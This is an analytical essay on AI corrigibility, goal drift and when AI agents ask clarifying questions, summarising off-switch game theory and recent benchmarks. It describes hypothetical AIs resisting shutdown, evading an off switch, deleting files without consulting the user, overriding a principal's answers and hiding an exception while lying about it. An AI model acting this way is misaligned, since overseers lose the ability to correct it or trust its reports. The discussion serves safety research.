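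Dong and colleagues' results show that these estimates can be poor. When they raised the cost of a question to 0.2 in the guessing games, their agent scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate estimates, asking only when the expected benefit exceeded the cost would not have done worse on average than never asking, so the agent probably overestimated what the answers were worth. The models' probabilities were also less accurate for diseases, where the stakes were higher, than for animals. Lin and colleagues tested agents on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

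In those guessing games, the researchers told the agent how much each outcome was worth. An AI in an office has to estimate this. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that the manager meant deletion, but it scores wrongly deleting the files at −5 when it should be −100. It then values her answer at 0.15 instead of 1.1, so if asking lowers its score by 0.5, it deletes the files without asking. Being too sure of what she meant can have the same effect.

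Drift can distort both estimates, so the thrifty shopping assistant would conclude that asking the woman about brands wastes her time. Herd's threshold for consequential acts doesn't depend on how sure the AI is of the principal's meaning, but it still depends on the AI's estimate of the stakes. It would also require the AI to ask more questions.

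## Why a confident AI stops asking or discounts the answer

Suppose the AI cleaning up the office manager's files has drifted. For months it worked on folders full of duplicates, where people who asked for a clean-up wanted deletion, and it now takes "clean up" to mean "delete" everywhere. It is 99.9 percent sure that the office manager wants her old files deleted. Using the scores from earlier, it expects her answer to raise its score by 0.11, but asking would lower the score by 0.5. It therefore deletes the files without asking and expects a score of 9.89.

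But the manager's meaning hasn't drifted. Among managers who might give that instruction about files like these, still only one in five wants deletion, so the expected score from deleting is −78. Asking would have scored 10, minus 0.5 for the question. Before that deduction, her answer would have raised the expected score by 88, which is 800 times the gain the AI estimated.

The rule works well for an AI whose confidence is accurate. With these pay-offs, the AI should stop asking once the chance that she meant deletion passes about 99.5 percent, and an AI that is wrong only once in a thousand such cases is right to go ahead. The drifted AI goes wrong because it uses its mistaken belief to decide whether to ask. If its confidence had reached only 90 percent, it would have valued her answer at 3.6, asked, and learned of its mistake. Lowering the penalty for asking to 0.1 would help a little,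 since the AI would then ask at 99.9 percent, but not at 99.99 percent.

### Why an unsure AI defers

Some researchers hope that an AI kept unsure of what people want will consult them. They study this with assistance games, in which the AI and the human share a score that depends on something only the human knows. What the human does, including any correction, is then a clue to the score. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the usual way of training chatbots, in which human raters judge single replies. This discourages a model from asking a question first or hedging.

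Their own assistant helps a player build a house in a game based on Minecraft, without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the player has in mind. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high. When the player broke one block, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. With a simulated player, it cut the number of blocks the player had to place or break from about 200 to 158. Together they finished 80 percent of the house on average, compared with 71 percent for the player alone.

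Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a much smaller game to ask when an AI would let a human stop it. A robot is considering an act worth *U* to the human, where *U* may be negative and the robot doesn't know its value. It can act at once, switch itself off for a score of 0, or announce the act and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. A rational human lets it proceed only when *U* is positive, so waiting has an expected score of E[max(*U*, 0)]. Without the human, the best the robot can do is the larger of E[*U*] and 0. And it is always true that

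E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is strictly larger whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Waiting is then the best choice, even if the robot is fairly confident in its plan.

The same inequality produces the values in the file example. Here *U* is the value deletion adds compared with archiving, which is 4 if the manager meant deletion and −110 if she meant archiving. An AI that is 99 percent sure she meant deletion expects 2.86 from deleting at once and 3.96 from proposing deletion and waiting. The difference, 1.1, equals the value of a perfect answer. It falls to 0.11 when the AI is 99.9 percent sure and to zero when it is certain.

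This assumes that the human never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. When they allow for human error and give the robot a bell-shaped belief about *U*, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from waiting becomes

Δ = *σ*² · E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| · Pr(*C*).

Here *π*′(*U*) is how steeply the human's chance of allowing the act rises with its value, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot becomes more confident, *σ*² shrinks, and the risk of a mistaken human decision starts to outweigh the benefit of what the robot could learn. In the file example, if an AI that is 99.9 percent sure thinks that more than about 2.7 percent of the manager's decisions are wrong, it would rather delete at once than wait, even if waiting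 did no harm.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is no use to them. Hudson points out that the result also depends on the AI already trying to serve the human's interests, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Even such an AI may resist shutdown if it knows things the human doesn't, according to a finding by Garber and colleagues cited in *The Oversight Game* (2025).

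### When the AI's model of the principal is wrong

An AI can be unsure about one thing and badly wrong about another. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how this affects the off-switch result. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for an assistance game.) In his example, a robot chooses between a safe act worth 1 to the human and a risky act that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. One time in ten, a programmer has also made a sign error, so the robot counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

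The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because it expects that action to yield more than 1 in either case. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey an order to shut down either. The disaster happens 5 percent of the time and lowers the human's payoff by an average of 2.5, more than the 2 the human could gain from the robot at best.

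Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down when told to, whatever it believes. Now the human can order the safe act and then order a shutdown. A working robot obeys the first order and earns 1, while a faulty one ignores it but then shuts down and earns 0, so the average is 0.9. However, if the faulty robot can find a way to avoid the switch, it will do so. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably fix this. A large reward makes even a working robot shut down, while a reward that exactly makes up for what the robot loses leaves it indifferent, so any trivial benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make it do so. Carey would prefer a small, separately verifiable module that watches for shutdown commands and works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors.

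The error can be subtler than a reversed sign. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns what a human wants from the human's orders and then does what it thinks best. With a correct model, it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys, and better if the human sometimes makes mistakes. It also becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best.

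In simulations, they then removed some of the things the human cared about from the robot's model. The robot disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes did worse than if it had obeyed. Adding irrelevant things to the model made the robot more obedient and did little harm. For example, an office AI might know the age and size of each file but have no concept of a legal duty to keep records. When the manager tells it to keep some huge files from 1998, it can't find a reason for the order, so it concludes that she has made a mistake.

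Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot test its own model before relying on it. The robot obeys its first ten orders whatever its own reasoning recommends, and counts how often that reasoning would have led it to do the same. If the orders and its reasoning often differ, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In their simulations, a robot that ran this test did better than one that didn't when its model was incomplete, and just as well when its model was complete.

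Carey objects that the test relies on the robot correctly recording what the human ordered. An office AI that recorded both archiving and deleting as "cleaned up" would find that it agreed with the manager every time, and might then delete everything. The test also happens at the start, so it would miss later drift unless the AI repeated it.

### Fully updated deference

An AI that defers because it is unsure has less reason to defer as it learns, even if its model is sound. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When the AI starts making blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI can now rule out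 blue, but it doesn't know which of the other two is right. Shutting down may be better than guessing if people would pursue the right one after switching it off.

Yudkowsky points out that the AI can do better by refusing to shut down, finding out which theory is right and then acting on it. In the essay's version, the AI asks people their favourite colour, learns that it is red, kills everyone and fills the universe with red paperclips. The AI asks a question and uses the answer, but the answer corrects only the colour, because the AI was never in doubt about the paperclips.

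Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a similar limitation in their game. If the robot can learn about *U* in other ways, it may disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. An AI that has read ten years of the office manager's email might think it has little left to learn from her.

Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, replied to Yudkowsky in the same essay. He argued that an AI that is still unsure will act cautiously and ask permission, and that it could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had ruled out every better theory from the start. He added that if they had excluded the exact truth but included something very close to it, people would still get nearly everything they wanted, probably far more than they could achieve without the AI.

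Yudkowsky answered that the AI doesn't have to become certain before it stops investigating. It stops when the drawbacks of gathering more evidence outweigh the benefits, and it can predict this point and protect itself in advance. The same rule led the drifted AI to delete the files at 99.9 percent. The essay suggests that the two men mainly disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct.

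Ivan Vendrov defends the uncertainty approach against the usual counterexample, in which none of the AI's theories matches what people want. He attributes this to a flaw in the AI's starting beliefs and considers an AI without that flaw. He argues that if such an AI refuses to shut down because it expects to serve people better by continuing, it is either right or mistaken, and a more capable AI should make fewer mistakes of this kind. He concedes that developers under competitive pressure may select for AI systems that act effectively over ones with accurate beliefs, but he considers this a separate problem.

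Paul Christiano replied that many researchers wanted corrigibility because they doubted anyone could get those starting beliefs right. They hoped an AI would accept correction even if it was learning the wrong thing. The problem of fully updated deference shows that uncertainty alone can't ensure this, since the AI still needs a way of learning that leads to the right answer once it has all the evidence. Christiano allowed that the approach could still be useful for a while if AI systems remain far from having all the evidence. Vendrov largely agreed, and thought even a temporary solution would be valuable because it would provide more time.

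Christiano's point seems stronger for an AI that drifts. Vendrov's defence assumes that the AI interprets the evidence correctly, but drift can change that interpretation. The developers may have launched the office AI with sensible beliefs about what "clean up" means. Months later, it has become 99.9 percent sure of the wrong meaning, and it will interpret the manager's next message based on that belief.

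### Asking without heeding

Even if a confident AI does ask, it may not change its mind. Suppose the thrifty shopping assistant is 95 percent sure that the woman wants the cheapest version of everything. It asks her, and she says no. The assistant thinks that people describe their own wishes correctly 90 percent of the time. Its new confidence that she wants the cheapest version is

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.68.

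If the AI considers mistakes in either direction equally bad, it will keep buying the cheapest version, just as it would have if she had said yes. Since no answer can change what it does, asking has no value, and under the rule it shouldn't ask even if asking has no downside.

The woman could tell the assistant again. If it treats her second "no" as fresh evidence, its confidence falls to 19 percent and it changes its behaviour. But if it thinks she is repeating the same mistake, it remains 68 percent sure.

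The office AI is even harder to persuade. If it also thinks that the manager's answers are right 90 percent of the time, her instruction to archive the files lowers its confidence in deletion only from 99.9 percent to 99.1 percent. Deletion has the higher expected score here whenever the AI is more than 96.5 percent sure, so it would still delete the files.

One remedy is for the AI to give less weight to what it believed beforehand. Milli and colleagues tested a robot that adopts whichever goal best explains the human's orders, regardless of how likely that goal seemed before. It obeys any first order that makes sense under some goal, and it acts the same whether it overestimates or underestimates how reliable the human is. If the shopping assistant worked like this, it would accept the woman's "no" as final, but it would also ignore whatever it had correctly learned about people before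 meeting her.

Another remedy is for the AI to infer more from what people do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a human and a robot who take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Only the human knows which shape they are building.

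Suppose the human wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. An ordinary robot interprets this as if the human were working alone. Someone building the first shape would always put a block at the side, while someone building the second would do so half the time, so the odds of the first shape double. If the robot began with probability *b* that the human wanted the first shape, it now has 2*b*/(1 + *b*). When *b* is below one third, this is still less than one half, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. The human can't prevent this by putting a block on top instead, because that is already a mistake. So no move by the human can correct a robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape.

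Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the human chose the move to tell it something. It infers that a block at the side means the first shape, because someone who wanted the second shape would have sent a clearer signal by putting a block on top. If the human is perfectly rational, this one move makes the robot certain of the right shape, even if it initially gave that shape only a 1 percent probability.

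With the files, the AI would assume that nobody who wanted them deleted would answer "archive them", so that one answer would lower its confidence in deletion from 99.9 percent to zero.

The mathematical guarantee holds only if the true goal is among those the robot is considering, each goal has its own signal, sending the signal has no downside for the human, and the human chooses almost perfectly. Earlier work had questioned robots of this kind because they may misread people who aren't trying to signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that even when the robot wrongly assumes the human is signaling, it responds more to what the human does, which gives the human more control. They tested the method only on the block-building example, where the human moves before the robot in every round, so the robot never has to decide whether to ask.

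### When the answer is an instruction

Herd's proposal avoids the problem of discounted answers more directly. In an assistance game, the AI tries to work out what the human wants and do that, so it treats an answer as evidence, which other evidence can outweigh. The AI in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* aims instead to follow instructions, so it treats the manager's answer to archive the files as a new instruction. It archives them even if it remains 99.1 percent sure that she would be happier with them gone, much as Herd's perfect employee doesn't arrange the boss's holiday without asking.

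The formal work gives this some support. Carey's robot became worth having once it obeyed shutdown orders regardless of its beliefs, and Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience while their models of people are unreliable. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes the related argument that even small flaws in an AI's long-term vision of a good world may be dangerous if the AI pursues that vision as hard as it can. An AI that follows instructions safely doesn't need such a vision, so it can tolerate larger errors in its motivations.

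But an instruction can bind the AI only once the principal has given it, and a confident AI may not ask for one. The drifted office AI was 99.9 percent sure of what the manager meant. Herd's AI also needs beliefs about meaning, so it can drift in the same way. If it did, it would delete the files, sincerely believing it was following her instruction. Treating answers as instructions therefore helps when the AI would otherwise discount an answer, but it doesn't make the AI ask.

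Developers could deal with those by requiring the AI to ask before any deletion, however sure it is. Asking lowers the AI's expected score from 9.89 to 9.5 when its 99.9 percent confidence is accurate, but raises it from −78 to 9.5 when the AI has drifted as far as in the example. So the requirement is worthwhile if the AI has drifted this badly in more than about one in 225 of the cases where it is this confident. Herd's rule of checking before consequential acts would help in the same way.

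If the AI must follow the principal's answer, it must do so even when the answer is a mistake. Obeying the manager causes a loss of 4 if she says "archive" but wanted the files deleted, and a loss of 110 if she says "delete" but wanted them archived. Developers could therefore have the AI obey at once when she tells it to stop, but ask her to confirm any permission to do something it can't undo. Carey's proposed module is similarly one-sided, since it responds only to orders to shut down.

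An AI that treats answers as instructions may still misinterpret them, and it may stop treating them as binding. If it came to care about being helpful, for example, it might start to treat the manager's words as evidence of what would help her. Herd is wary of giving an AI this goal because he doesn't want to leave the meaning of "helpful" to the AI. An AI might also come to prioritize its earliest instructions and obey later ones only where they don't conflict. The manager couldn't correct this by telling it to change its priorities, because that would be a later, conflicting instruction.

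She could also bring back the original problem herself by telling the AI to do whatever it thinks best with the old files. To follow that instruction, the AI has to act on its own estimate of what she wants, and it is 99.9 percent sure she wants them deleted. A commenter on *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* suggests a similar instruction, asking whether people could just tell an instruction-following superintelligence to go and do the right thing without further supervision.

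## How often current models ask when instructions are unclear

The drifted office AI deletes the files because it sees nothing to ask about. Researchers have mostly tested an easier case, in which the request itself is unclear. The model must notice this, ask about it, and use the answer to do better work. Models often manage one of these steps but fail at the next.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

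In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested separately whether models recognise ambiguity and whether they ask about it. They took 1,000 factual questions from an existing collection, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Ten models had to answer each question in one test and judge whether it was ambiguous in another.

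When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models spotted 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. But when asked to answer the questions, they typically did so more than 95 percent of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but for only about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions.

The gap is probably smaller than it appears from these figures. Several models also called most of the clear questions ambiguous, so they caught many ambiguous ones simply by using that label often. GPT-4 tended to call questions clear, correctly labelling about 90 percent of the clear questions but at most 27 percent of the ambiguous ones. The answering test also told the models to answer directly, which discourages questions. And asking a model whether a question is ambiguous prompts it to consider a possibility that it would otherwise have to think of itself.

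Su and Cardie then gave the models background passages from Wikipedia. Average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46 to 55 percent, but the models asked for clarification even less often and got no better at recognising ambiguity. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treated the passages as a sign that the question had an answer.

The models also pointed out names shared by several people more often than human readers did, and unclear scope much less often. The question "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" has unclear scope because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle.

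These models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5, and were already old when the study appeared in May 2026.

### Do newer models ask more?

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested GPT-5.4 and two smaller models as research agents, which search the web and write long reports. They first looked at how three junior researchers reworded queries after a disappointing report. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query added information to the first, most often about scope. The team then removed the same kinds of information from queries in three existing benchmarks.

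When all of this information was missing from a query, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13 to 18 percent of runs, depending on the benchmark. In 55 to 74 percent, it gave no indication that anything was missing. In the rest, it stated an assumption and continued. The two smaller agents asked in at most 2 percent of runs. When a query lacked only its scope, GPT-5.4 asked in less than 2 percent of runs.

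The reports' scores for meeting the user's needs fell by 26 to 65 percent, but their sources supported their claims about as well as before, so a reader could easily miss the problem. One query asked about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, one of the smaller agents wrote mainly about people coughing up blood, and its score halved.

When details were missing, the agents relied less on the user's query for search terms and apparently more on what the models had learned in training. If agents fill in missing details from habit, drift can affect their work more when instructions are unclear.

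Agents ask much more often when they have an obvious way to do so. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks in three benchmarks to make 285 unclear versions. They ran agents on each version to see whether the missing information mattered. The agents always failed on some versions, had mixed results on others, and reliably worked out what was missing in the rest. The team then gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, a language model that knew the original task. The table shows how often each model used the tool.

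| Model | Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | Office work (TheAgentCompany) | Code repair (SWE-Bench Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Agents could work out some of the missing details without asking, most often in code repair, so the ideal rate of asking is below 100 percent. But this can't explain why GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of the code repair runs and Gemini 3 Flash asked in none.

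One sentence in the prompt also strongly affected how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions. When Pu and colleagues told it that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When they told it that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124, and the answers raised its average progress score by 17 points instead of 26. It was sensible for the model to ask less when questions were more disruptive, but a principal who asks not to be disturbed gives up some corrections.

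### Asking useful questions

A model that asks often can still ask poor questions. Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for faults in the agents' questions. Among the runs where GPT-5.2 asked something, the reviewing model found a problem with the quality of the question in 97 percent and judged that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38 percent. Across the models, the most common fault was packing several questions into one.

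*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that advanced models struggle to ask useful questions about ambiguous coding requirements. Models that reason at length before replying can write better code when the requirements are complete, but they weren't much better at asking about gaps. They may try to work through the problem alone when a short question would settle it.

A model also has to know when to stop asking. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, score a whole conversation with

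*R* = *U* − *C* − *P*.

Here *U* is 1 if the assistant identifies what the user meant and 0 if it doesn't. *C* is a deduction for every word or part of a word the assistant writes. *P* is the sum of penalties, such as those for questions that don't bear on the ambiguity or that come after the user's meaning is clear. Regret is how far the assistant's score falls below that of a reference strategy. If an assistant finds the right meaning but loses 0.25 to *C* and *P*, while the reference strategy scores 0.9, its regret is 0.15. In tests on factual questions and product recommendations, models with similar accuracy differed substantially in how efficiently they asked, how well they coped with unhelpful users and when they stopped.

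### How much the answers help

In Pu and colleagues' tests, the simulated user's answers to models' questions often helped a great deal. Each model had three attempts at a task and needed to succeed at least once for it to count as solved. On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47 percent of the unclear versions without the question tool and 78 percent with it. The other models gained between 21 and 32 percentage points. Opus had solved all the original tasks, because the team chose tasks that it and two other models could solve. The answers therefore made up a little over half of the difference between its scores on the unclear and original versions.

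In code repair, GPT-5.2 rose from 69 to 91 percent with the tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not improve with the tool, but it had already reached 79 percent without it.

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues ran a larger test in October 2026 on newer models, including GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and in the others the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Constraints are rules about what the agent may do, such as which files it may open. The team ran every version three times with each pairing of five models and four harnesses (the programs that manage what a model sees and run its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

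A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and met every constraint in the complete version, including those the instructions had left out.

Nobody replied when an agent asked a question, so Huang and colleagues estimated how the agents would have done with a reply. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. If an agent asks in 20 percent of its runs, all of those runs fail, and it succeeds 75 percent of the time with complete instructions, its estimated success rate rises by 15 percentage points.

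| What was unclear | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
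| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

According to these estimates, answers to clarifying questions would mostly help agents finish work they had left undone. When the instructions omitted the goal, the success rate would nearly triple. But answers would prevent few constraint violations. Agents that hadn't been told about a constraint finished the task as often as usual but almost always violated the constraint.

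The gain for constraints is small largely because the agents rarely asked about them. No run succeeded when the constraints were missing, so the whole gain of 3.2 points comes from runs in which an agent asked something. If those tasks were about as hard as the rest, agents must have asked in only about one run in twenty. The same calculation for missing goals gives about three runs in ten. By the team's method, an agent that always asked about missing constraints would have done as well as one with complete instructions.

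Pu and colleagues' results support this reading. On their tool-use tasks, answers about constraints raised success by 29 to 45 percentage points. However, these constraints were details an agent needs to get the right result, such as a budget or what makes a customer a "top" customer. An agent can finish a task without knowing that some files are off limits, so nothing prompts it to ask.

Huang and colleagues' estimate also rests on the optimistic assumption that an answer supplies everything that was missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't fully recover even with a cooperative simulated user.

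How often agents asked for clarification depended more on the harness, the software around the model, than on the model itself. With a harness called NullClaw, agents asked in an average of 27 percent of runs with unclear instructions, compared with 9 to 11 percent with the other three harnesses. Developers may therefore be able to make an existing model ask more often by changing its harness.

### Claude Code in everyday use

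Benchmarks use simulated users and invented gaps in instructions, while Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

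Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons Claude Code stopped in 500,000 completed turns, where a turn is a stretch of work between messages from the user. The most common reason, at 35 percent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Claude Code stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21 percent of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13 percent, to request passwords or other access in 12 percent, and to get approval before acting in 11 percent.

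Offering a choice and seeking approval together make up 46 percent, and both resemble the checking that Herd describes. Benchmarks that count only questions about unclear wording would miss much of this behavior.

Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent). A question might have prevented some of these interruptions.

Anthropic warns against reading too much into the rise in questions. Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it stops. The data also come from one company's product and mostly concern software, where people can test the results fairly easily. The counts don't measure how much the answers improved the work.

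Users also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval for each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, though they may also be attempting harder tasks.

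Requests for approval appear no matter how sure Claude is. When approval is automatic, a mistake gets corrected only if Claude notices that it is unsure or the user notices the mistake, and gradual drift is harder to notice than a failed test.

Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. An agent could instead ask only before irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. If that figure is roughly right, this rule would leave more than 99 percent of actions uninterrupted. However, the agent would have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and the figure depends on Claude's judgement of each action in isolation.

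### Why training discourages questions

Su and Cardie blame the lack of questions partly on training that rewards replies people rate as helpful. To a rater who sees only one reply to "Who played Annie?", an actress's name looks like a complete answer, and it may even be right for the film the rater had in mind. A reply that asks which film the user means contains no answer, so it looks less helpful, and a model trained on many such ratings learns to guess.

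Rewarding the final answer after a whole conversation doesn't necessarily fix this. Li and colleagues tried it with the small model they trained to answer queries about financial tables. The model could ask a simulated user questions, and a good question could raise its final score. But it asked about only 9 percent of the ambiguous queries in testing, up from none before this stage of training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a model tries, so a model that almost never asks has little chance to learn that asking helps.

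Their method, CIGAsk, therefore directly rewards the decision to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, and loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous one or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear query without asking earns only the usual reward for a good answer. To apply these bonuses and penalties, the researchers need to know in advance which queries are ambiguous.

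A second reward measures how much the user's reply helped:

IG = log *P*(*y* | *h*, *u*) − log *P*(*y* | *h*).

Here *y* is the correct answer, *h* is the conversation up to and including the question, and *u* is the user's reply. A fixed copy of the model estimates both probabilities, so the measure doesn't change as the model learns. If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20 to 80 percent, IG is about 1.39. Li and colleagues multiply this by 0.3, giving a reward of about 0.42.

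In one example, the user asks for the "operating loss carryforward" from a table that covers two years. An untrained model asks for more context, receives the same request again and answers incorrectly. The trained model asks which period the user means and answers correctly.

Both rewards mattered. With only the reward for helpful replies, the model asked for clarification on about 17 percent of the ambiguous queries. With only the reward for deciding to ask, it asked on about 76 percent, but its answers were less accurate than with both. The habit carried over to some extent to two sets of general knowledge questions that it hadn't trained on. The fully trained model asked for clarification on about 6 and 9 percent of those questions, so it didn't start asking about everything.

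### Rewarding good questions

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model called CLARITI to ask questions about incomplete reports of software faults. It puts its questions to a simulated user, then passes the answers to a separate coding agent. Its training rewards questions that meet four conditions:

- The report doesn't already contain the answer.
- The question is specific to this report, so that it wouldn't fit any other equally well.
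- The user can answer it.
- It asks for the kind of information that most helps the agent fix faults.

The second and third conditions are in tension, since a vague request for more details is easy to answer, but the answer gives the agent little information. A user can share an error message or a software version but is unlikely to know the order in which hidden parts of the program run.

The coding agent fixed 22.4 percent of the faults when no questions were asked, 36.8 percent with CLARITI's questions, and 41.6 percent when it had the full report. GPT-5's questions led to a similar 35.6 percent, but GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions, compared with 3.0 for CLARITI.

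Even so, the simulated user could answer only about 37 percent of each model's questions. When the team trained a version without the reward for answerable questions, the agent fixed 24.4 percent of the faults, hardly more than with no questions. In one case, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, while CLARITI asked none.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained a model by rewarding it for good questions, as scored by another language model on qualities such as relevance, clarity and specificity. A second reward taught the model to mark its reasoning and its questions in the right format. Neither reward depended on completing the user's task, but in simulated conversations about bookings and reservations, the model's success rate rose from 25.6 to 46.2 percent, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Training that compared successful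 conversations with ones that failed because the model hadn't asked did almost as well, at 45.7 percent.

Acikgoz and colleagues didn't penalise needless questions, and they warn that a model trained this way might learn to ask long or repetitive ones to earn reward. The judge also rates each question before anyone knows whether the answer will help, so a model could learn to ask questions that score well but don't help the user.

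These three methods used mostly cooperative simulated users and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. The results show that training can produce better questions, but not how well the same rewards would work on the largest models or with people who are busy or mistaken.

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. It considers a model's ability to recognise its own uncertainty and raise problems with people an important safety property that complements permission systems and human oversight. But this approach relies on the model recognising ambiguity or uncertainty, so it offers little protection when a model has drifted and is confident that it knows what the user wants.

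### Questions the tests would count as mistakes

Nearly all these tests concern the user's wording. Researchers choose ambiguous requests or remove information, and they know what a good question would uncover. This design doesn't suit a goal question, because the way the AI reads a request may have changed even when the request is clear.

Suppose the thrifty shopping assistant receives a shopping list that specifies every brand and size, and asks the woman whether she wants it to save money on her shopping in general. This question could undo months of drift, but several of these tests and training methods would penalise it or leave it unanswered. CIGAsk would subtract 0.3 because the request was already clear. Ta and colleagues' scoring would also penalise the question, because it doesn't bear on any ambiguity in the request. Pu and colleagues' simulated user answers only questions about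 the information they removed, so it would tell the assistant to use its best judgement.

Training of this kind could therefore make a model better at task questions and less likely to ask goal questions. If some of the skill carries over, it might instead make the model more likely to ask goal questions, but none of these studies tested this. A test would have to keep the instructions clear and change the agent's memory or goals.

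## Whether an AI can notice that its own goals have changed

A changed goal may not seem unclear to an AI the way an ambiguous request does. To notice the change, the AI has to compare its current goal with something else, such as the principal's original words or its record of past choices. Drift can make these comparisons unreliable. The thrifty shopping assistant still has the woman's first instructions, but it reads them as a request to save money. Its record shows months of cheap purchases that she accepted, so it appears to have been doing its job.

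### The operator's friends

The researcher Steven Byrnes has described how an AI could stop being corrigible without noticing anything wrong. The AI starts out trying to do whatever its supervisor wants, and studies psychology to understand her better. It learns how much she cares about her best friend. It then reads, in a book on consciousness, the argument that whenever she imagines her friend's feelings, a faint copy of the friend exists in her mind. The AI already tends to adopt her attitudes towards people, which is partly why it is helpful, so it begins to care about the friend too. Then it wonders what it would do if she ever tried to hurt the friend, and decides that it will help her with everything except that.

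The AI expects the exception never to matter, but it would now disobey an order covered by the exception. Byrnes adds that if the person instructing it told it to obey her without exception, it would keep the exception and lie about it.

The AI never has a reason to ask her anything in this story. Tests of its behaviour would probably miss the change too, because the exception so rarely applies. Byrnes makes the same point about an AI that does whatever its supervisor wants unless this would wipe out the Amazon's frogs. Such an AI might look more than 99.9 percent corrigible, yet it would resist any attempt to remove the exception.

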